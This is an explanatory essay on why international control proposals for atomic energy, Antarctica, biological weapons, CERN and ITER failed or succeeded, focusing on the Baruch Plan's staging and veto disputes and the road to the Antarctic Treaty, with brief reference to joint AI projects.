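# Why Proposals to Put Dangerous Technology Under International Control Have Failed or Succeeded

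## What does it mean to put a technology under international control?

International control is any arrangement in which states accept binding outside limits on a technology, run it jointly, or let an international body run it. Scientists and diplomats of the 1940s used the phrase for atomic energy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) take it to have meant effective international regulation of atomic weapons and of the science and materials behind them. Governments have since argued over arrangements for biological weapons, Antarctica, particle physics and fusion power, and people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) now look to those cases for guidance.

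All these proposals raise the question of when a state will give up control of a technology that makes it powerful. States usually refuse, and those that agreed often gave up less than the word "control" suggests. It therefore matters exactly what each government offered, what it got in return, and whether it could see what the others were doing.

### Dual use, verification and the veto

A technology is dual-use when its peaceful and military uses are hard to separate. Uranium is the standard example, since the same mines can supply a power station and a bomb. A simple ban on such a technology is unattractive because it would also eliminate the peaceful benefits, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that this reasoning led the planners of the 1940s to look for a more elaborate arrangement. They then had to decide which activities were dangerous and which were safe. American planners hoped to rely in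 part on "denatured" fuel, nuclear material that a country could burn in a reactor but could not turn into a weapon. Denaturing of that kind is technically impossible. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to a United Nations commission in June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that the public had overestimated denaturing and that the line between dangerous and safe work was "not hard and fast", so any treaty would have to allow for redrawing it.

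Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, through means such as on-site inspections, surveillance flights and records of who holds how much material. Access wide enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival what to attack or copy, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. But weak verification leaves everyone exposed to breakout, in which one party leaves or breaks the agreement to gain a quick military or technical lead. Baruch told the commission that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an international plant on its own soil might need twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. His own plan would have spread such plants around the world and so shortened the warning time it relied on.

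A veto is one party's power to block a decision that the others support. The best-known one belongs to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove it in cases where a state had broken the atomic agreement. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported for the New York Herald Tribune that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, would accept majority votes in the daily work of inspection but not on punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think this veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction if the agreement broke down would have been a threat of war.

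Vetoes exist under other names too. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), published in the United Nations' treaty series, lets new measures take effect only when every state with a vote at the meeting has approved them. Staging, the order in which parties give things up, can have the same effect, because a state whose turn comes late can withdraw at little loss to itself once the others have disclosed what they have. Zaidi and Dafoe see a "hidden U.S. veto" of this sort in the Baruch Plan, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its resources to a survey before the United States gave up much.

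### Four degrees of surrender

The cases differ in how much control over a technology national governments give up, and a four-step scale is enough to sort them.

The weakest form of international control is a promise of restraint, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. In return, they have a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. The convention has no standing inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office.

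The next step up is restraint with inspection. The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of latitude 60°S, and each voting party may appoint observers to check that others are complying. Observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station and installation, and to ships and aircraft where they load and unload. The voting parties may also inspect any part of the continent from the air. The observers are nationals of the states that appoint them, and no administrative body oversees the treaty, according to *Antarctic Treaty*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

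On the third step, states jointly build, own, fund and govern a new facility, and they keep whatever they have at home. Examples of such joint projects are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. CERN's convention gives each member state one vote in the governing council (FCDO, 1960). Other joint bodies weight votes in proportion to each member's payments, shares or use.

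At the highest level of international control, a country transfers a capability it already has to an international body. Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how. Other countries, which did not yet have bombs, would give up the right to build them and let the authority take charge of their uranium.

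The American expert group behind the plan, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed from the start that inspection alone would not be enough, and meant international ownership to help with verification. If countries may lawfully run the same plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds one still has to work out what the owner intends to do with it. Under international ownership, any plant run by someone other than the international authority would be a violation whatever its purpose, which Baruch called an "unambiguous danger signal".

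The Soviet counter-proposal, which came five days after Baruch's speech, belongs near the opposite end of the scale from his plan. Gromyko called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months. Each country would set the penalties in its own law, and a committee under the Security Council would oversee compliance.

The scale measures who runs a technology, not how much a state gives up. No government gave up a weapon or a military secret to join CERN, yet CERN ranks higher on it than a treaty that required states to destroy their biological arsenals. Joint projects also differ from monopoly projects, whose members agree that nobody may do the same work outside the project. The authority Baruch proposed would have had a monopoly over the dangerous part of atomic energy, while CERN is a joint project whose members have always been free to build accelerators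 at home.

### Why two laboratories belong in the comparison

Governments set up CERN and ITER to do research together, not to contain a danger. The *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* commits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. ITER's purpose is to show that fusion power is feasible. Its founding agreement, available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, includes an article on peaceful uses and non-proliferation, but the members came together to build a machine too expensive and uncertain for most of them to want to attempt alone.

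They are included here because advocates of joint AI projects cite them as models. The idea also appears in mainstream policy writing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists "a joint AI megaproject" among the ways governments could steer computing power, the main physical input to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). It also has an appendix on the analogy between computing power and uranium. Its nineteen authors disagree about which of the options, if any, would be desirable.

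So proposals for AI draw on two largely separate traditions. CERN and ITER are evidence about whether governments, including rivals, can jointly fund a project and sustain it for decades. They are much weaker evidence about whether governments will stop building something at home, because neither project required that. Intelsat, the international satellite communications organisation, and Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company, come closer to having both features. In each, states shared a technology that was both strategic and profitable.

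### Three meanings of success

People who say that an agreement succeeded may mean that the necessary states adopted it, that the parties kept it, or that it achieved its purpose. These come apart in practice:

- The Baruch Plan never became a treaty, so there was nothing to keep, and the arms race it was supposed to prevent went ahead.
- The twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty all ratified it, no state has since tested a weapon or set up an openly military base there, and the continent has stayed peaceful.
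- Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale, and biological weapons have still not become widespread.
- CERN's members signed, kept paying and got the physics they wanted.
- ITER's seven members signed and have stayed, but the reactor is unfinished and has yet to demonstrate anything about fusion.

Even the word "adopted" can mislead, because a body may approve a plan it has no power to put into effect. On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report built on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss called it a triumph for the American plan. But the commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union, the state whose agreement mattered most, had not agreed. It tested its first bomb in August 1949. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the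 world's stock of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Biological weapons are the most awkward case. Guthrie (2026), in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, a series of daily reports from the talks in Geneva, accepts that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) lacks formal verification and an institutional structure, but still credits it with "a major part" in keeping these weapons from spreading as many had feared. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise describes a strong norm that states have struggled to turn into working institutions. Guthrie may well be right, but the claim is hard to test. Governments might have avoided biological weapons even without the convention, because the weapons are unreliable and dangerous to their owners.

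The table compares the five main cases. The figure for Antarctica comes from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), which lists 29 of the 58 parties as having a vote. UNODA counts 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, while SIPRI counts 190. The lower number matches EEAS's *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), in which the EU's diplomatic service welcomed the two newest members as the 188th and 189th. The later figure for CERN is from CERN (2017).

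| Case | Date | Parties | What states had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposed 1946 | 12 states on the UN commission | Put dangerous atomic work under an international authority; the US to give up its bombs | No treaty; arms race |
| Antarctic Treaty | Signed 1959, in force 1961 | 12 signatories; 58 parties in January 2026 | Keep the continent free of military activity, set territorial claims aside, admit inspectors | In force, and the continent is at peace |
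| Biological Weapons Convention | Open for signature 1972, in force 1975 | 189 | Never make or hold biological weapons; destroy stocks | Nearly universal; a major secret breach; no formal verification |
| CERN | Convention signed 1953 | 12 founders; 22 members in 2017 | Pay for a shared laboratory and publish its results | A leading centre of particle physics |
| ITER | Agreement signed 2006 | 7 members, counting the EU as one | Build and pay for a shared fusion reactor | Under construction, years late |

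### How far a handful of cases can go

Five cases, or seven with Intelsat and Urenco, are a very small, non-random sample. They are all famous, which skews the selection. CERN is well known partly because it worked, while a laboratory that governments discussed for two years and then dropped would leave few records and would never appear in a list like this one. The list also omits the campaign of the 1920s to 1940s to put aviation under international control, which Zaidi and Dafoe regard as the next best parallel to the atomic case, though far fewer people have heard of it.

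The circumstances differ as much as the technologies do. Baruch and Gromyko represented wartime allies who were falling out. They were negotiating months after the most destructive war in history, about a weapon that had just destroyed two cities. The Antarctic negotiators were discussing a continent with no native population. With so many differences and so few cases, almost any single factor can be made to look decisive. Historians also know much more about American decisions in 1946 than about Soviet ones.

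Zaidi and Dafoe have the same problem more severely because they study only one episode, and they point out that a single large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore put less weight on the outcome and more on the process leading to it, such as what decision makers believed, what information they had and how they responded to it. The same approach suits a comparison of several cases. The outcomes of six or seven agreements prove little, but a record of why a particular government refused a particular clause is good evidence about that refusal and gives some idea of what another government might reject.

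## Why did the plan for a UN atomic authority fail?

Historians can follow the American side of the atomic negotiations almost clause by clause. The story begins with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. Bohr urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling atomic energy, because he expected an arms race otherwise. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". It had no details on verification, existing factories or who should do what first. Bohr thought he had made an impact, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe he had mostly led Roosevelt to think that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

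In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of America's wartime science, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. In November 1945, Bush gave Secretary of State James Byrnes a fuller plan, the first to set out stages. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information, and scientists would get free access to one another's basic research. UN inspections would follow, with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after that.

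Byrnes had taken a harder line until he noticed that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He then adopted a version of Bush's plan. Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, had made an important change to it, allowing work on a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took the plan to a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945 but left out key passages on stages, and an annoyed President Truman made him put them back. The ministers agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission. At Soviet insistence, it answered on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

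### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

The United States now needed a detailed position. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. The committee sought advice from a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and wrote most of their text, which the State Department released in March as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

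Leneice Wu, an analyst at the Library of Congress, reconstructed the consultants' reasoning in a 1972 study for Congress, also called *The Baruch Plan*. They reasoned that because most of the steps from ore to a bomb are also steps from ore to a power station, inspectors would have to watch every step if countries ran their own plants. This would require many highly skilled inspectors, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want such police work. They expected the presence of so many foreigners to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". They also thought a government that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, which would undermine the system.

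The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own all uranium and thorium from the mine onward. These were the only known natural sources of nuclear fuel, and because mining is the first step toward a bomb, detecting an illegal mine would give other countries the most warning. The authority would also refine the ore, separate the isotopes and run the reactors that made plutonium, taking over the existing American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff would learn of any new route to a bomb before a cheating country could use it. The consultants hoped this work would attract able people who would not want to work only as inspectors.

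The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance". If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, each side would have some, and no state would have to fear that joining had left it defenceless. The drawback was the shorter warning time that Baruch's own figures implied.

Countries and companies could still run research and power reactors under licence, using denatured fuel. Oppenheimer proposed denaturing the fuel by mixing it with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a country could not remove the additive by ordinary chemistry and would need a large, conspicuous plant. The line between "safe" and "dangerous" activities depended heavily on denaturing. The consultants wrote only that such material would not "readily" lend itself to explosives, and other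 scientists attacked the idea within weeks. Twenty-five years later, Wu noted, nobody had demonstrated it in practice.

Uranium also turned out to be less rare than the planners thought. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised Baruch, doubted from the start that anyone could manage every source. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much ore that controlling the mines was no longer workable. So even if every government had signed in 1946, the authority would probably have needed a redesign within about ten years. This was a serious flaw, but it does not explain why the plan failed, because the diplomats deadlocked over other issues long before the assumption that uranium was scarce proved wrong.

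The consultants also deliberately left some questions open. They did not say whether the authority should destroy the existing American bombs or pass them to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think they avoided this choice because each option had vocal opponents. They also kept quiet about enforcement and the veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

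Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He drew his advisers mostly from business and finance, and the members of Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups declined to stay on under him. By June he had made four main changes:

- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
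- No permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.
- The process would open with a survey of Soviet raw materials.
- Private companies could keep mining and refining, under the authority's supervision.

The last change came from mining executives and John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's team. Hancock argued that international ownership went against private enterprise and that no country would hand over mines that yielded uranium as a by-product of something more valuable. That was a reasonable point, but the consultants had proposed ownership to keep inspection to a minimum, so less ownership meant more inspection. When Hancock said that he preferred inspection anyway, Acheson told him that the Russians would not accept it as the main safeguard. Wu records that the two men never settled the matter.

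Gromyko replied that a ban should come first and a system of control afterwards. He said little about mines or reactors and kept the details of the control system vague. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought Gromyko's proposals "really constituted no plan at all".

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns and runs them | Private or national mines under the authority's "dominion" | No international ownership |
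| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| First step | Information, released in stages | Survey of raw materials | Ban on making and using bombs |
| American bombs | Given up last | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Left open | Swift sanctions with no veto | National law, with the veto kept |

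### Who would have had to go first?

In mid-1946 the United States had a few bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and overseas bases. The Soviet Union had a very large army, a secret bomb programme and a territory that outsiders could hardly enter. Neither the consultants nor Baruch fixed every step of the transition, but the American sequence ran roughly like this:

1. The Soviet Union opens its uranium and thorium resources to a survey. The United States learns how much ore its rival has and probably something about how far its scientists have got. The Soviet Union learns little in return. If the Americans walk out now, they keep everything they had and take the information with them.
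2. The authority takes control of raw materials and its inspectors start work. The Soviet Union must stop its bomb programme or run a growing risk of discovery. The United States releases technical knowledge bit by bit but can go on making bombs, since the consultants had set no date for stopping. It could still leave at the price of some secrets, while the Soviet Union would have lost time that it could not recover.
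3. The authority takes over the plants. Here the United States gives up something expensive for the first time. The Soviet Union has much less to hand over.
4. The United States disposes of its bombs. Only now does the Soviet government get what it most wanted. The temptation to leave also changes sides, because a Soviet Union that had learned how the plants worked, and still had the larger army in Europe, would lose less from a collapse than it would have at the start.

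Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, objected to this order in the summer of 1946. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe reproduce, he wrote that Moscow had just "two cards" to play: American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium and thorium. He argued that the United States was asking to see both cards at once, and would then decide whether to continue the game. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* similarly asked why the Americans should go on producing bombs through most of the transition.

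Wallace proposed a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" in a letter to Truman of 23 July (Wallace, 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*). He also asked Truman to imagine the positions reversed, with Russia holding the only atomic bombs and operating air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. Truman later asked him to resign.

Wallace was right about the imbalance, but his remedy of agreeing on the sequence in advance would have fixed only part of it. It would have stopped the stronger side from adding conditions halfway through, but would not have changed who was exposed at each step. The report that the UN commission adopted that December included some of what he wanted. Kihss lists among its recommendations that the treaty should specify the steps and that the commission should determine when each was complete. But the Soviet Union could expect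 to lose most votes in that commission.

Gromyko's order had the opposite fault. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs within three months in exchange for a promise, with no working inspection to check whether Soviet scientists were keeping it. The Soviet government could have withdrawn and lost almost nothing. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, so the ban on production would have mattered more than the destruction. But secrecy was so tight that nobody in the American government, including Truman, had a clear idea of the number. When Lilienthal took an inventory in 1947, the president was visibly shocked at how few there were.

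The United States and the Soviet Union could not trade concessions step for step because they had nothing equivalent to offer. The United States could rebuild any bombs it gave up, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines secret again once it had revealed them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a symmetric bargain would have been easier to find if both sides had started with similar weapons and armies.

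Soviet leaders also had some reason to fear that inspectors would help guide an attack, since American generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Political scientists have since formally modelled this trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing a country to attack. According to the historian Adam Ulam, quoted by Wu, Moscow was also anxious to hide its weakness after the war, because Western ignorance of the country's condition was one of its best diplomatic assets.

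### The quarrel over the veto

Still, much of the public argument was about the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace all argued at the time that the veto hardly mattered, because no Security Council rule could stop the other powers from acting against a state that broke the treaty. The commission came close to admitting this when it noted in its report that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

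The best argument for Baruch's position is that without a veto the UN could have imposed penalties short of war in its own name. But he seems to have held to it partly because, as Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, he had oversold the issue to the American public and left himself little room for compromise. The Soviet attachment to the veto is easier to understand, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

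The UN Atomic Energy Commission's vote on the American plan in December 1946 did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union. On 5 December the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, had begun pressing for a decision, while his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to go through the proposals item by item. On 30 December the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, and only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining.

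Accounts differ on where and when the vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but Kihss, who reported on the meeting, describes a vote of the Atomic Energy Commission. The agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947) supports Kihss's account. It lists the report as one that the commission's chairman had sent to the Council by letter on 31 December, which is probably why some later histories give that date for the vote.

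The Council could not agree, and in March 1947 it sent the matter back to the commission. The Soviet Union voted outright against the commission's second report that September, and in the summer of 1948 it vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, but the vote had only propaganda value because the Assembly could not bind anyone. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, judges that the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

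The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet test. By then the US stockpile had grown from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to 50 in 1948. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Summerscales estimates that the arms race eventually produced well over 50,000 weapons.

### Overconfidence, secrecy and Congress

The longer the United States could expect to be the only country with the bomb, the more it would give up by sharing it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union was about twenty years behind. Bush and Conant estimated three or four years, and the Soviet Union took four, but Groves's view prevailed. Byrnes told Baruch's team that the Russians probably knew nothing, citing as evidence that Conant had learned nothing on the subject during a visit to Russia.

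Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the Anglo-American purchasing trust controlled 97 per cent of output, and he thought that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and lacked the technique to use it quickly. Because the effort was secret, few people could test his reasoning, and those inside the project who disagreed, such as Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, were hindered by rules that kept its branches from talking to one another. A simple calculation might have raised doubts. The Soviet economy produced roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project in 1946 alone, an observation Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman.

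The belief in a long monopoly directly affected the bargaining. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch as concluding that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Negotiators who expected the monopoly to last had little reason to improve their offer. Even so, an accurate forecast might not have changed American policy much. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and many officials thought only the bomb could offset Soviet troops in Europe. They would have wanted to keep it even if they had known the monopoly would last only four years.

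Domestic politics further limited the room for negotiation. Byrnes had shut powerful senators out of his atomic diplomacy in late 1945, and they responded by getting Truman to promise that no information would leave the country before safeguards were in place. In February 1946 the press revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Historians disagree about whether the espionage damaged American trust. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley for the view that it did, and Gregg Herken, who wrote *The Winning Weapon*, for the opposite view. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

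Congress was also deciding who should run atomic energy at home. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in July 1946, barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared international safeguards effective. Wu points out that the act did not rule out the Baruch Plan, because it gave any future treaty precedence over its own rules. But a foreign government could easily read the act as a sign that the Americans meant to keep their monopoly. The fight over the law also distracted the plan's natural supporters. The historian Barton Bernstein found that American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on securing civilian control at home than on examining the proposals for international control.

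### Was there ever a chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. They point to the staging problem, the threat that inspection posed to the Soviet Union, weak support in both governments, and the quarrels over Europe and Iran. They think better staff work in Washington would not have changed the result. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where the Soviet Union accepted a junior role, the two sides had equal forces, or leaders feared an arms race far more than they did. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

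Much of this rests on a judgement about Stalin, for which the evidence is thinner. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, discusses documents from Stalin's papers. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn complained to his superiors that the Soviet delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed.

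Holloway does not read this as a concession, though it looks like one on paper. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He also wanted to keep the Americans from gaining anything politically from their monopoly, so he needed a respectable alternative to propose. Forty years later Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A memory that old may be unreliable, but Gromyko had no obvious motive to make his own side look less sincere than it was.

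Other historians have doubted that the Americans were sincere either. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, describe Gromyko's plan similarly, as propaganda and perhaps a way to learn about the American programme. The consultants who wrote the March report seem to have believed in it, according to Bernstein and Herken, whom Zaidi and Dafoe also cite. Baruch was at best weakly committed in June. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for show. The charge of propaganda therefore describes American policy in the autumn of 1946 much better than in the spring.

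The idea of a missed chance goes back to participants such as Oppenheimer, who called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of working through the UN. He still considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report before Baruch altered it, but cites no Soviet document as evidence. Some people place the missed chance earlier, at Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Craig and Radchenko disagree, and find that Truman was more inclined to cooperate with the Soviet Union at the start of his presidency than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

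On balance, the evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe on whether any treaty could have stopped the Soviet bomb in 1946. It is harder to say whether the two governments could have agreed on something smaller, because the formal proposals were all sweeping. Stimson had sketched a more modest bargain in September 1945. The Soviets would refrain from developing atomic weapons, and in return the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. The proposal had no safeguards, some of the cabinet thought he wanted to give the bomb away, and it did not become American policy.

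### The weaker agreements that followed

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons, in a programme called Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union dismissed this as propaganda but later joined the talks that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Summerscales calls the IAEA a weaker version of the authority planned in 1946. That authority would have owned nuclear materials and run the dangerous plants, whereas the IAEA mainly checks and regulates plants that belong to others. Sharing the technology sometimes backfired. Summerscales counts France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful help and later made weapons.

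Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear materials in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their arsenals, and they promise little more than to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

This arrangement avoided the staging problem because it did not require the United States to destroy its bombs or the Soviet Union to open its territory, so nobody had to decide the order of those steps. By then, satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling also let the two rivals monitor each other better from outside. In 1946 the American government had offered to give up all its bombs, though only after a long and one-sided process, whereas the 1968 treaty did not oblige any nuclear power to give up any.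 In 2005 Williams put the world's stock at 27,000 weapons.

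## Why did rival states agree to share Antarctica?

The first attempt to put Antarctica under international control, in the 1940s, also failed, even though the continent had no bombs and hardly any people. Seven states had claimed parts of it by then: Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France, Norway, Argentina and Chile. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the peninsula that points towards South America, and the dispute had brought armed ships to the area. The United States had made no official claim and recognised no other state's claim.

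### The refusals of 1948

In the summer of 1948 American officials proposed that the United States and the seven states that claimed parts of Antarctica "merge and join" their claims. An Antarctic Commission with one representative per state would have been "the actual government of the territories under its charge". The first draft made the continent a UN trusteeship, although its drafters admitted that the UN had set up trusteeships "for the development of peoples, not penguins". Britain objected that a UN role would let the Soviet Union interfere, and the Americans switched to joint sovereignty by the eight states. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I* includes the American drafts and the replies.

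American officials did not think the land was worth much. They wanted to keep the Soviet Union out and to end a dispute that embarrassed the United States because it was close to Britain and had defence commitments in Latin America. The United States planned to announce its own claim to put itself on an equal legal footing with the other countries, then suspend that claim once the agreement took effect.

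Each claimant would have handed land it regarded as its own to a commission whose other members could outvote it. The commission was to decide by a two-thirds majority, so if all eight members voted, the other six could have overruled Argentina and Chile together.

Only Britain and New Zealand were broadly willing to accept the plan for an international regime. Argentina rejected it even as a basis for discussion, saying that national territory could not become part of such a regime. Norway replied that scientists could cooperate without one. It added that the draft left out the South Shetland and South Orkney islands, where some of the most acute disputes were, so Norway would give up sovereignty without ending the disputes. French officials were reluctant to renounce their claim, and Australia's ambassador said his government had never seen the need for an international administration.

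Chile also refused. Bowers (1948), the American ambassador, reported in *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister thought no Chilean government could abandon its claims "without serious collision with public opinion". Chile proposed instead that the interested states exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions would not strengthen anyone's claim. The arrangement would last five years or more, leaving time to look for a final settlement.

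When Chile's ambassador in Washington raised a similar idea in August, Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett answered that time was short because one person in the world could upset any agreement. The ambassador thought Lovett meant Britain, and Lovett had to explain that he meant the Soviet Union.

Britain, Argentina and Chile did reach a much smaller agreement that winter. In parallel statements, reprinted in *Territorial Claims in the Antarctic* (1949), each told the others that it foresaw no need to send warships south of 60°S that season, except on routine visits. The United States also came to support Chile's idea. Benjamin Hulley, a State Department official, later suggested basing further talks on an American rewording of Chile's proposal. The main idea of the later treaty was therefore available about ten years before it was signed. But *Tethered to an iceberg* (2009), a history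 of American policy in those years, finds that this approach made it harder to exclude the Soviet Union.

### Soviet scientists on the ice

The International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide programme of coordinated research on the Earth and its atmosphere, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, had scientists working in and around Antarctica. Time magazine reported in 1959 that three of the four active Soviet bases were on land claimed by Australia.

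American policy was slow to adjust. Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, circulated a draft policy that still aimed to "exclude our most probable enemies". The draft proposed that the United States announce a territorial claim around 1 January 1959, but not before the International Geophysical Year ended, to avoid disrupting scientific cooperation. It also cited evidence that the Soviet expeditions meant to stay. India had meanwhile tried to put Antarctica on the UN's agenda, partly because it worried that nuclear weapons might be tested there.

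Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had favoured excluding the Soviet Union from Antarctica and making a wide American claim, but by March 1958 he had changed his mind, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958). He saw no way to remove the Soviets without force, and he expected an American claim to provoke rival ones. He wanted to demilitarise the whole area, because Australia was worried about Soviet bases and he thought the United States should be too, if not immediately then over the next twenty years or more. Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still wanted the Soviets kept out and doubted that bases there were practicable. Donald Quarles, the acting defence secretary, thought everyone would like to exclude the Soviets but agreed that it was impossible.

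That May the United States invited the eleven other IGY countries to a conference. Their diplomats prepared for it in Washington, and had held 46 informal meetings by May 1959. The American negotiator, Paul Daniels, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, and described their talk in *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959*. The two men largely agreed on peaceful use and inspection, and their positions on claims were similar. After further meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the only remaining disagreements were over who could join later and how to settle disputes.

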